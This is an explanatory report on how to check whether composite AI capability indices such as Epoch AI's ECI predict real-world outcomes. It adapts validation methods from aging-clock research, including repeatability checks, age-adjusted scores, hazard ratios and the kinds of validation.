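# Validating composite AI capability indices against real-world outcomes, with methods from aging-clock research

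## What capability indices and aging clocks are

A composite capability index is a single number for an AI model's general capability, computed from the model's scores on many separate tests. Analysts use these indices to compare models and track progress over time. An aging clock is a formula that turns biological measurements, often chemical marks on DNA, into an estimate of how old a person's body is or how fast it is aging. Both combine many measurements into one number, which may or may not correlate with outcomes people care about outside the test. Aging researchers have spent more than a decade checking their clocks against disease and death, while research on capability indices has mostly been limited to the tests themselves.

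### Benchmarks, indices and training compute

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the AI testing firm Artificial Analysis, describes several. Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks that a model must carry out by typing commands into a computer, and automatic tests check whether each task passes. HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, and another AI model checks whether each answer matches the correct one.

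Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that benchmark scores near 0% or 100% do little to show which of two models is more capable. Models improve quickly, so nearly all of them may soon get full marks on a test that once separated them well. The test then no longer works for comparing models across years. Composite indices get around this by putting easy old benchmarks and hard new ones on a single scale.

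The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the most important index for this report. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, inferring each benchmark's difficulty from the results of models that took several of them. It set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, scores 150. The scale has no maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of the METR time horizon (described below) when the index launched. Epoch AI has also estimated that the best closed models have led the best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) by 8 points on average since January 2026, or about four months of progress.

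The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is simpler. Version 5.0.1 is a weighted average of nine evaluations in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. Artificial Analysis sets the weights itself.

Two other measures often appear beside these, although neither is strictly a composite of many benchmarks. The first is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert needs, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. This figure measures the difficulty of the tasks, which are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, not how long the model can work alone. Since May 2026 METR has warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time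 horizons above 16 hours. The second measure is the Arena rating, which is based on public votes. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors to the site compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and a statistical model for paired comparisons, similar to the one used for chess ratings, turns the votes into scores.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Analysts often use it as a rough stand-in for capability because more computation has tended to produce better models. Unlike the four measures above, it records what went into a model and involves no test of the model itself. Compute data is also often missing. Comments on Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describe it as much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, which are the models most people want to know about.

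### From a blood sample to an age

Most aging clocks read DNA methylation. Small chemical tags called methyl groups attach to DNA at particular places, known as CpG sites, and the pattern of tags shifts as a person gets older while the genetic sequence stays the same. To get a reading, a laboratory extracts DNA from a blood sample and runs it on a chip that measures, at several hundred thousand sites, what share of the DNA copies carry the tag. The clock uses only a few hundred of those sites. It multiplies the share at each one by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For a clock with 513 sites, the whole calculation is

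clock age = b₀ + b₁m₁ + b₂m₂ + … + b₅₁₃m₅₁₃

where each m is the methylation at one site, each b after the first is that site's weight, and b₀ is a constant.

The builders fit the weights using data from people for whom they already know the quantity they want to predict. Penalised regression searches for the weights that best predict that quantity, with a penalty for each weight it uses, so most sites drop out. The three generations of clocks differ in which quantity their builders chose to predict.

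The first generation of clocks was trained to predict chronological age, the time since birth. Horvath (2013), in *DNA methylation age of human tissues and cell types*, gathered 7,844 non-cancer samples from 82 data sets, covering 51 tissues and cell types. He fitted his clock on 39 of the data sets and tested it on another 32. The regression selected 353 of 21,369 methylation sites. In the test data, the clock's estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with chronological age, and half were within 3.6 years of it. The Hannum clock, from the same year, works only on blood. It uses 71 sites and was built from 482 samples. The review *Brain age and other bodily 'ages'* reports that its estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with age in 174 independent samples.

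A birth certificate already gives a person's age, so a clock that reproduced it without error would add nothing. Any information about health has to come from the clock's errors, the gaps between predicted and actual age. Simpson and Chandra (2021) recall in *Epigenetic age prediction* that this was the basic doubt when the clocks first appeared, because an error might reflect the person's biology or merely an inaccurate clock. Levine, Lu and colleagues (2018) argued in *An epigenetic biomarker of aging for lifespan and healthspan* that training a clock to predict calendar age can also exclude sites that change little with time but differ between healthy and unhealthy people of the same age.

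Their remedy, which started the second generation of clocks, was to change what the regression predicts. They first built a "phenotypic age" from ordinary clinical tests. They used 42 clinical markers plus age to model the risk of death in 9,926 American adults with more than 23 years of follow-up. Nine markers stayed in the model, including blood glucose, a measure of inflammation and the white blood cell count. They then used blood methylation data from 456 people in an Italian study to train a clock to predict this phenotypic age instead of calendar age. That clock, PhenoAge, is the 513-site formula above.

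GrimAge is fitted more directly to mortality. In *DNA methylation GrimAge strongly predicts lifespan and healthspan*, Lu, Quach and colleagues (2019) tried to estimate the levels of 88 blood proteins from methylation and did moderately well for 12 of them. They also estimated how much a person had smoked. They then regressed time to death on these estimates, age and sex, and the regression kept seven proteins and the smoking measure. The result is a mortality risk, which they converted to years by stretching and shifting the scale until its average and spread matched those of real ages in their training data. A "year" of GrimAge is therefore a convention, like a point of ECI, and doesn't by itself measure how much longer anyone will live.

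Third-generation clocks measure how fast a person is aging. *DunedinPACE, a DNA methylation biomarker of the pace of aging* (Belsky, Caspi and colleagues, 2022) uses data from a study of 1,037 people, a single-year birth cohort born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972–1973. Researchers had measured 19 indicators of the heart, kidneys, lungs, gums and other organs at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45. Belsky and colleagues estimated how fast each indicator was changing in each person, added up the 19 rates, and scaled the total so that 1 means one biological year per calendar year. The slowest participant aged at 0.40 and the fastest at 2.44. They then trained DunedinPACE, a clock that uses 173 DNA methylation sites, to estimate this two-decade pace from one blood sample taken at 45.

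Using a single birth year largely removes cohort effects, which are differences that come from growing up at different times. Fitting a clock to people of mixed ages means comparing, say, someone born in 1930 with someone born in 1980. They differ in age, but they also grew up with different food, smoking habits and infections, which can leave marks on DNA too.

### Age acceleration and the hazard ratio

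Age acceleration is how far a clock's reading is above or below what is expected for a person's chronological age. The simplest measure, which Horvath used, is the clock's reading minus chronological age, so a 50-year-old whose clock reads 56 has an age acceleration of 6 years.

Lu and colleagues used a second method, which is now more common in outcome studies. They fitted the straight line that best predicts clock age from chronological age across everyone in the study, then took each person's distance from that line. If the line predicts a clock age of 52 for a 50-year-old, the same person is only 4 years ahead. Clocks tend to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people, so plain subtraction gives a result that is still correlated with age. The distance from the line has, by construction, no correlation with age. However, it depends on who else is in the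 study, so a person can be 4 years ahead in one cohort and 6 in another.

The word "acceleration" is a little misleading, because someone who is 6 years ahead at 50 may have gained those years in childhood and now be aging at an ordinary pace. A large consortium (Moqri, Herzog and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposed the name "age deviation" in *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions*.

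Researchers usually relate a clock to an event such as death by reporting a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which the event happens among people who have not yet had it. The hazard ratio is the factor by which that rate is multiplied for each stated increase in a predictor, so a ratio of 1 means no association. Levine and colleagues found a hazard ratio for death of 1.045 per year of PhenoAge, pooled over five samples and adjusted for chronological age. The ratio compounds with each year, so a 50-year-old with a PhenoAge of 56 has an estimated death rate 1.045⁶ ≈ 1.30 times that of a 50-year-old with a PhenoAge of 50.

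A 30% higher death rate can correspond to a fairly small difference in lifespan. Using one of the five samples, a cohort of women, Levine and colleagues predicted how long a 50-year-old would live given different clock readings. The median predicted age at death was about 86 for a reading of 40, 83.5 for 50 and 81 for 60, so each additional ten years on the clock went with two and a half fewer years of life. The size of a hazard ratio also depends on the increase in the clock reading it describes. Some studies report it per clock year and others per standard deviation (a measure of how widely readings spread), so comparing them requires converting one to the other's unit.

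### Matching models to people

The parts of a clock study have counterparts for AI models, as follows.

| Clock research | Capability indices |
|---|---|
| A person | An AI model |
| Methylation at chosen DNA sites | Scores on chosen benchmarks |
| Clock age | Index score |
| Chronological age | Release date |
| Age acceleration | Date-adjusted score |
| Smoking history and other facts known without the clock | Training compute and other facts known without the index |
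| Disease or death | A consequence in the world |
| A cohort of people | A set of models |

A model's date-adjusted score is its index score minus the score predicted from its release date. The prediction comes from a line fitted to the release dates and index scores of a set of models. If the line predicts 148 for a model's release date and the model scores 152, its date-adjusted score is +4. At Epoch AI's figure of 8 points per four months, that model would be roughly two months ahead of the trend.

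This adjustment serves the same purpose as in clock research. Old people die more often than young people, so any measure that rises with age, such as the amount of grey hair, will predict death. Similarly, newer models score higher, have more users and bring in more money. An index could therefore correlate with users and revenue even if it added no information beyond a model's release date.

Judged against the three generations of aging clocks, today's capability indices are at an early stage. Epoch AI fits the ECI to benchmark results, Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by judgement, METR fits its curves to success on tasks, and Arena fits its ratings to votes. Unlike PhenoAge and GrimAge, none of these indices has weights fitted to later real-world outcomes. They may still predict such outcomes, since the first clocks predicted death to some degree without being trained on it, but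 that link has to be shown.

The comparison is weak in several places, including the row for release date. A model's release date never changes, so it resembles a person's date of birth more than their age. The rise in index scores over time is therefore a cohort effect in Belsky and colleagues' sense, because later models score higher as a result of being built differently. Clock researchers try to remove such effects, but for models they make up the whole trend. A single model also has no obvious counterpart to DunedinPACE, since a fixed version does not decline after release. Only a series of models or the field can have a pace.

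Models are also few, and many of them are related. In June 2026 ProPakistani, a news site, reported that Epoch AI had ranked 198 models on the ECI, whereas Lu and colleagues tested GrimAge on 6,935 people. The 198 models amount to fewer than 198 independent data points, because a handful of companies made many of them and successive versions share data, methods and sometimes a parent model. Lu and colleagues had a milder form of this problem because one of their cohorts, the Framingham Heart Study, includes relatives. They split that cohort by family, using 622 families to build the clock and 266 to test it, so that no family was in both groups. The equivalent for AI would be to split by developer, which would leave far fewer groups.

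Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which may be the most serious difference from aging clocks, since DNA samples are not tuned to a methylation chip. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) lists independence of the test set from the test-takers among the known conditions for a valid benchmark, and a company that tunes its model towards a benchmark breaks that condition. Epoch AI accepts that such tuning can lead the ECI to overestimate some models, and it sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do more of it. If so, the error is worse than random noise because it raises one group of models relative to another, and part of a high date-adjusted score may reflect effort spent on tests. Keeping questions private helps somewhat. Artificial Analysis, for instance, does this for the 657 tasks in one of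 its nine evaluations.

AI models also have no outcome comparable to death, which happens once to everyone, is officially recorded and is not disputed. A company may withdraw a model because a cheaper one has replaced it, so withdrawal is weak evidence of how capable the model was. A model's effects also depend on its price, the software around it, who uses it and for what, and the same model can save time in one office and waste it in another. There is also less time to observe those effects. Lu and colleagues followed people for 13.7 years on average, while a leading model may have a successor within months.

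So the comparison is best used to organize existing work. We know of no published study that applies the whole clock procedure to a capability index, from repeatability to outcomes to interventions, though one may exist. Existing research mostly concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it claims to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets out the usual logic that if two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that is above average on one should be above average on the other, and the two should agree more closely with each other than with a history quiz. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers about AI, uses the ECI to measure the capability of the models in those papers. When it used the Artificial Analysis index instead, which covered 55% of the papers, two of its main effects kept their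 direction. This is reassuring about the audit, but it only shows that one index agrees with another.

*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026), a position paper about AI agents (systems that plan and use software tools over many steps), comes closest to the clock approach. It argues that aggregate scores fail to predict what an operator would see in deployment, and that the field should rank evaluations by predictive validity. It defines predictive validity as the correlation between a model's rank on the tasks used for scoring and its rank on tasks outside that sample. This is a stricter test than most leaderboards face, but the paper acknowledges that parts of its programme are still untested. Its definition would still accept a second benchmark as the outcome to predict, which in clock research would be like checking one blood test against another instead of against death records.

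## Checking that the index gives a repeatable number

If a model's score changes when the model doesn't, the score can't predict an outcome well. So before comparing an index with real-world outcomes, a researcher needs to know its reliability, which is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between models rather than noise. The ECI is a good index to examine because Epoch AI publishes its formula, code and tables of past scores.

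### How Epoch AI computes the ECI

The method comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the score that model m should get on benchmark b:

expected score = σ(α_b[C_m − D_b])

C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as the ECI. D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale. α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the bracket is zero, so the expected score is 50%.

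Epoch AI illustrates the slope with two benchmarks that share a difficulty of 145.4. The slope is 0.08 for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles.

| Model's ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | σ(0.08 × −5.4) = σ(−0.43) ≈ 39% | σ(0.21 × −5.4) = σ(−1.13) ≈ 24% |
| 150 | σ(0.08 × 4.6) = σ(0.37) ≈ 59% | σ(0.21 × 4.6) = σ(0.97) ≈ 72% |

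(Epoch AI reports 25% where this table has 24%, probably because it used a slope with more decimal places.) The same ten-point rise in ECI adds 20 percentage points on WeirdML and 48 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI therefore separates models with an ECI near 145 sharply, but models far above or below that level all score close to 100% or 0%.

Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope at once, using only the benchmark scores. A benchmark is rated hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is rated capable if it does well on hard benchmarks. The Bayesian fit starts by treating all capabilities and difficulties within a wide range as equally likely, then narrows them to the values that would make the observed scores probable. It doesn't use release date, developer or training compute. An index built partly from release dates would correlate with them by construction, so that correlation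 couldn't help validate it.

Real scores scatter around the curve, and the fit needs a description of that scatter. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and s_b is the noise level of benchmark b, the standard deviation of the scores is

2s_b√(μ(1 − μ))

This equals s_b when the expected score is 50% and shrinks as the expected score approaches 0% or 100%. With s_b = 0.1, the centre of Epoch AI's starting assumption for a typical benchmark, scores scatter by 10 percentage points around an expected score of 50% and by about 4 around 95%.

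Dividing the scatter by the steepness of the curve shows how precisely one score determines a model's ECI. If the difficulty and slope were known exactly and s_b were 0.1, an ECI estimated from an ARC-AGI score near 50% would have a standard deviation of about 2 points. The standard deviation would be 5 points for a WeirdML score near 50% and nearly 10 for an ARC-AGI score near 99%. This explains why Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 0.1 and 0.9, after an adjustment that puts benchmarks on a common range. Epoch AI keeps all of a qualifying model's scores, including the uninformative ones.

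The fit produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model. Epoch AI publishes the mean as the ECI, with a 90% interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no interval because they anchor the scale. Epoch AI stretches and shifts every set of plausible values so that these two models always get their fixed scores. All other intervals describe positions relative to those two.

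The anchors' measurement error still affects every other model's score. If GPT-5's benchmark results overstated its capability by one point, the measured gap between the anchors would be 21 points. Epoch AI would rescale that gap to 20, and a model that should score 160 would get 158.6. The effect grows with distance from the anchors. In Epoch AI's scores of 1 September 2026, GPT-5.1, which scores close to an anchor, has an interval of 148.6 to 150.8. Claude Fable 5, at 162.5, has a wider interval of 159.3 to 165.8, although part of the extra width probably comes from a shortage of benchmarks hard enough to test it.

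### Why the units are arbitrary

The formula uses only the difference between capability and difficulty, multiplied by the slope. Predicted scores therefore stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. The data can't determine where zero is or how large a point should be, so someone has to choose both.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, instead set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older language benchmark, to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 and GPT-5 scored 2.65, and the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. Rescaling so that those two models score 130 and 150 turns the yearly gain into about 13 points. Neither figure by itself shows how fast AI is improving, because both depend on the choice of scale.

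Epoch AI says that the absolute slope of a trend in ECI is meaningless, but that a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. It estimated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models (those trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. The ratio of those rates, about 2.3, would be the same whatever zero point and unit the index used.

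A different curve could space the models differently. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the spacing comes entirely from the assumed S-shape. On the standard curve, moving from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 counts as one unit of capability, and moving from 50% to 88% counts as two. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%. It fitted their data about as well as the S-curve, explaining 86.8% of the variation in scores against the S-curve's 86.4%, so goodness of fit doesn't settle which spacing is right.

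For most purposes this is a small problem. The essay reports that ECI scores correlate at about 0.97 with the models' plain rank order, so any sensible curve would give a similar broad picture. The problem matters more for claims about acceleration, because they compare score gains at different points on the scale. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024. The ratio of the new rate to the old was 1.85, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date of the change ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

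The essay offers a rival explanation. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, and their fitted slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. Reasoning models are especially good at these tasks. If the mix of benchmarks shifted towards their strengths just as they arrived, the shift could appear in the fit as extra capability. Epoch AI points out that METR's time horizons sped up in the same year. The essay replies that METR's task set also combines short, easy tasks with longer ones that probably separate models more sharply, so both measures may share the flaw. It calls its own explanation "far from conclusive", which seems fair. Another reason for caution is that when Ho and colleagues simulated progress with no acceleration, their detection method still reported acceleration 38% of the time on average.

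A speed-up in 2024 is still the simplest reading of the data, but that reading depends on the curve and the mix of benchmarks. Refitting the index with other curves, and with only benchmarks older than the models they score, would test it. A validation study can avoid part of the problem by checking that its results also hold with ranks in place of ECI scores.

### What moves a score when the model stays the same

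Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, has had at least four ECI scores. An early Epoch AI table, in which the newest models date from that month, lists it at 138.1 without extended thinking and at 142.5 with up to 32,000 tokens (fragments of text) of reasoning before it answers. It scored 146.4 in Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis and 146.9 in September 2026. The lowest and highest scores differ by almost 9 points, or more than seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

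Test settings account for the gap within the early table. On a mock version of a mathematics competition, the model scored 36% without extended thinking and 78% with it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose from 136.2 without thinking to 139.2 with the largest thinking allowance. These are real differences in what the system can do, so the index should reflect them, but they mean that a model's name alone doesn't identify what Epoch AI measured. Some other differences look more like noise. GPT-5 nano scored 139.2 at medium reasoning effort and 138.8 at high effort, and o1 also scored slightly lower at high effort than at medium.

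When a model had results from several settings on the same benchmark, Ho and colleagues used the highest. This is a reasonable way to estimate what a model can do at its best, but the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high, and the excess grows with the number of attempts. If four settings were equally good and each result had independent, normally distributed noise, the best of the four would on average exceed the true value by about one standard deviation of that noise, while a model tested once would have no such bias. Developers who publish only their best results create the same bias without readers being able to see it. Epoch AI tries to limit it by running some benchmarks itself and by collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which report results whether or not they are flattering.

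Adding or removing benchmarks also changes scores. The method treats each benchmark as one item, however many questions it contains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would therefore roughly double its weight without adding information. They also refitted the index 100 times, dropping benchmarks at random each time. The yearly rate of progress changed little, with a median of 0.54 units and a 95% range of 0.43 to 0.64.

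That is good evidence that the overall trend is stable, but an individual model can still depend on which tests are included. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that uses images. Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Removing either benchmark would shift the two families relative to each other. (Whether one number can describe models with such different strengths is a separate question.)

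Ho and colleagues ran a test similar to a split-half check, in which testers divide an exam in two and compare the results. They estimated models' capabilities twice, once using benchmarks whose scores leading developers publish and once using other benchmarks. The models scored 0.12 units higher on the published set, equivalent to two or three months of progress. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps about as large, which suggests that the choice of benchmarks alone can shift scores by that much. The result therefore doesn't show that developers had tuned their models to the published benchmarks.

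Finally, refitting can change a model's score even when nobody has tested that model again. Epoch AI estimates model scores and benchmark difficulties jointly, so new results for one model change the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, which changes the scores of other models that took it. Its tables from December 2025 and September 2026 roughly show how large these changes are. Excluding the anchor, 33 models that scored above 140 in the first table also appear in the second. Half of their scores changed by about half a point or less, which is around two weeks of progress. Claude Haiku 4.5's score changed the most, from 140.5 to 143.0.

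Small moves can still reverse a ranking. In December GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, behind Gemini 3 Pro (154.0) and Gemini 3 Flash (152.9). By the following September it scored 153.3, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro (153.1) and Gemini 3 Flash (151.7). The 90% intervals overlapped on both dates, so neither ranking was secure.

### What happened when clock researchers measured one sample twice

Aging clocks had a worse version of this problem. *A computational solution for bolstering reliability of epigenetic clocks* (Higgins-Chen et al., 2022) compared repeat measurements of the same DNA samples, so any difference between readings came from measurement error. Across six prominent clocks, the readings differed by up to 9 years. At the hazard ratio that Levine and colleagues found for PhenoAge, 1.045 per year, a 9-year gap corresponds to a death rate 1.045⁹ ≈ 1.49 times as high, so the same person could look ordinary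 or seriously unhealthy depending on the reading.

Repeat measurements can give different ages because a clock adds up weighted readings from its sites, and the chip measures each site with some error. The larger a site's weight, the more an error there changes the estimated age.

Higgins-Chen and colleagues rebuilt the clocks by training them on principal components instead of individual sites. A principal component is a weighted sum of many measurements, chosen to capture a pattern in which they rise and fall together across people. An error at a single site barely changes the sum, because thousands of other sites contribute to it. With the rebuilt clocks, most pairs of repeat readings agreed to within 1.5 years.

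The fix has drawbacks. The rebuilt clocks need measurements at 78,464 sites instead of a few hundred, which rules out a cheap test that reads only a few chosen sites. It is also harder to trace an unusual reading to particular places on the DNA. And because a rebuilt clock's readings don't exactly match the old ones, and better repeatability doesn't establish a link with disease and death, researchers have to check that link again.

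The ECI has some of this protection because it pools many benchmarks, which limits the influence of an error in any one. Ho and colleagues mention a principal components analysis of nearly the same data, in which the first component roughly matched their capability score. But pooling only reduces errors that are unrelated to one another, and it leaves shared errors in the final number at full size. If a laboratory processes a batch of DNA badly, thousands of sites may shift together, and if a tester gives one model a larger thinking allowance than the others, most of its benchmark scores rise together.

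### Checks for a capability index

The closest equivalent to measuring a DNA sample twice is to rerun the same model on the same benchmarks with identical settings, and refit the index on each set of results. Epoch AI's intervals don't replace this check, because the noise term in its formula covers everything that pulls a score off the curve, including both luck in a particular run and a model's lasting strength in an area such as coding. Only repeat runs can separate the two. The record of each run should include the exact model version, the thinking allowance, the software around the model and the number of attempts.

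Refitting the index with one benchmark left out at a time shows how much a score depends on any single test. The current ECI has 41 benchmarks, so this takes 41 refits. Ho and colleagues reported that their simpler version of the fit took a few seconds, and Epoch AI's *Overview* links to public code, so outsiders can run the refits themselves. The largest change for each model is more useful to report than an average over models, which would hide the ones that depend on a single result. Related benchmarks are also worth leaving out together, since dropping one coding test has little effect if five similar ones remain.

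A researcher should also refit the index on the data that existed at an earlier date and compare the scores with today's. The comparison of the December and September tables above does this imperfectly, because Epoch AI had added models from before 2023 to the December fit. Epoch AI reports that the addition hardly changed the rankings, with the largest move being from 97th to 102nd place. A clean test would hold the method fixed and change only the data. Outcome studies also need these earlier snapshots. To test whether a score predicted something that happened in 2026, a researcher has to compute it from data available before then, or later benchmark results will leak into the prediction.

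The last step is to turn the noise into a reliability figure:

reliability = 1 − (variance of the noise ÷ variance of the measured scores)

The index's reliability depends heavily on which models are compared. Twelve of the models in Epoch AI's September 2026 table came out in July 2026. Their scores run from 145.2 to 161.6, with a standard deviation of 4.9 points. The 90% intervals imply noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, so the reliability is roughly 1 − (1.4/4.9)² ≈ 0.92, and the index separates the strongest of these models from the weakest very well. Five models from the first half of August scored between 155.2 and 157.1. Their standard deviation is 0.8 points, less than the 1.2 points of noise that their intervals imply, so the estimated reliability is effectively zero and the index can't rank them.

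These figures are approximate and could be too high or too low. Part of each interval comes from uncertainty in the anchors, which shifts neighbouring models' scores together, so the gap between two models may be known more precisely than their separate intervals suggest. Someone with access to the full fit could estimate that gap better by calculating it within each set of plausible values. But the intervals also leave out most of the effect of test settings and of Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks.

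The same dependence on range can make an index look more reliable than it is for a particular use. ECI scores for models from 2023 to 2026 run from 54 to 162, so a point or two of noise hardly matters. But most of that spread follows release date, and adjusting for date removes it while leaving the noise. Similarly, clock readings from people aged 20 to 90 look very repeatable because the real age differences are so large, but age acceleration removes those differences and keeps the measurement error. A study that uses date-adjusted scores should therefore report the reliability of those scores, not of the raw index.

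If the noise is random, as is usually assumed, the observed correlation with a perfectly measured outcome is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the reliability. If the true correlation between date-adjusted scores and such an outcome were 0.5, the observed correlation would be 0.48 with a reliability of 0.92 and 0.35 with a reliability of 0.5.

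## Choosing the use and the outcomes to test against

An index is valid only for particular uses. A score that identifies the best model for hard technical problems may be little help to a company choosing one to answer customers' emails. A validation study has to begin by stating who will use the index and for what decision, because the use determines which outcome to test it against.

Even within office work, how models rank depends on the task and how the work is scored. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* compares several models on AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work. Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% against a fixed rubric, and Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, scored 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 had the higher Elo rating on the same test, 1800 to 1785, based on head-to-head comparisons. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon trailed Fable 5.2 on both measures but beat it on AutomationBench, a test of business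 workflows, by 53.9% to 51.4%.

### Which kinds of validation carry over

The Biomarkers of Aging Consortium distinguishes five kinds of validation for aging clocks. Each has a counterpart for capability indices, though some correspond only loosely.

| Kind | Question about a clock | Counterpart for an index |
|---|---|---|
| Analytical | Are the readings accurate and repeatable? | Repeat runs and refits, as in the previous section |
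| Predictive | Do readings predict later illness or death, ideally in people whose data did not go into the clock? | Do scores predict later outcomes, ideally for models that did not go into the index? |
| Clinical | Does using the clock help, for example by adding information beyond age? | Does using the index lead to better decisions? |
| Biological | Does the clock reflect what is known about how aging works? | Does the index reflect what capability consists of? |
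| Cross-species | Does the clock also work in other species? | Does the index also work for other kinds of AI system? |

A clock can pass the predictive test by predicting death accurately but fail the clinical one because it gives a doctor no information that would change a patient's treatment. Similarly, an index might predict which models will sell well without helping anyone choose between two of them.

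Biological validation is harder to apply to AI. Aging researchers know something about the mechanisms of aging, and a clock is more informative if it measures part of a process that causes aging. AI researchers have no agreed theory of what general capability consists of, so the nearest check is construct validity. Cross-species validation is also weaker for AI. A marker that tracks aging in both mice and people probably reflects a process that evolution has preserved, which suggests that the process is fundamental. AI models from different companies learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so an index that works for all of them may only reflect what they share.

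Evidence of construct validity is also scarce for the benchmarks that go into indices. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) started from 46,114 papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024, and its 29 expert reviewers examined the 445 that introduced a new language-model benchmark or substantially changed an old one. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, even though a paper could meet this standard just by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, 31.2% of the papers made a comparison with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

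Those percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also stops at 2024, so it misses the newest benchmarks. Combining benchmarks reduces their separate errors, as the last section explained, but it doesn't fix the main problem, which is what they all leave out. If none of the tests involves a client who changes their mind halfway through a project, the index doesn't cover that either.

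### What people use indices for

One common use of an index is choosing a product. Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026 with a score of 65, but it took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task. O'Shei (2026), in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed*, concludes that it suits overnight work better than work a person has to wait for. Anthropic itself recommends starting with Opus 5.5 for most everyday coding and knowledge work. A buyer needs to know how many of their own tasks a model will finish to an acceptable standard, at what cost and how quickly. An index is valid for this use if it predicts these outcomes across the models the buyer is considering.

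Forecasters extrapolate the trend in an index or use the index to predict another measure. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* took scores from a chart Anthropic published and mapped them to METR's time horizon. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used the same relationship to predict a 50% time horizon of around 40 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026. The longest task in METR's set takes 30 hours, so METR couldn't check the prediction with its existing tasks. Even a successful prediction would only have linked one set of tests to another. A validation study for forecasts about jobs or scientific output should test the index against those outcomes.

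Companies and governments also use capability measures to trigger rules, such as stricter safety requirements for models above some threshold. Some laws set the threshold in training compute instead. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether AI has doubled the pace of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the company told the public in August 2026 that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from the private version of the company's report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

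No available measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed the threshold for automated research, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, disputed that decision as well. If an index triggers rules, it is most useful to measure how often it puts a model on the wrong side of the threshold and the consequences of each kind of mistake. A regulator would learn little about either from a high correlation across every model since 2023.

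### Anthropic's index and the detection of acceleration

The fourth use is detecting whether AI progress is speeding up. Anthropic introduced its own version of the ECI, the AECI, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's tests and risks. The AECI applies Epoch AI's method to about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few benchmark results connect the internal and public data, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with ECI scores.

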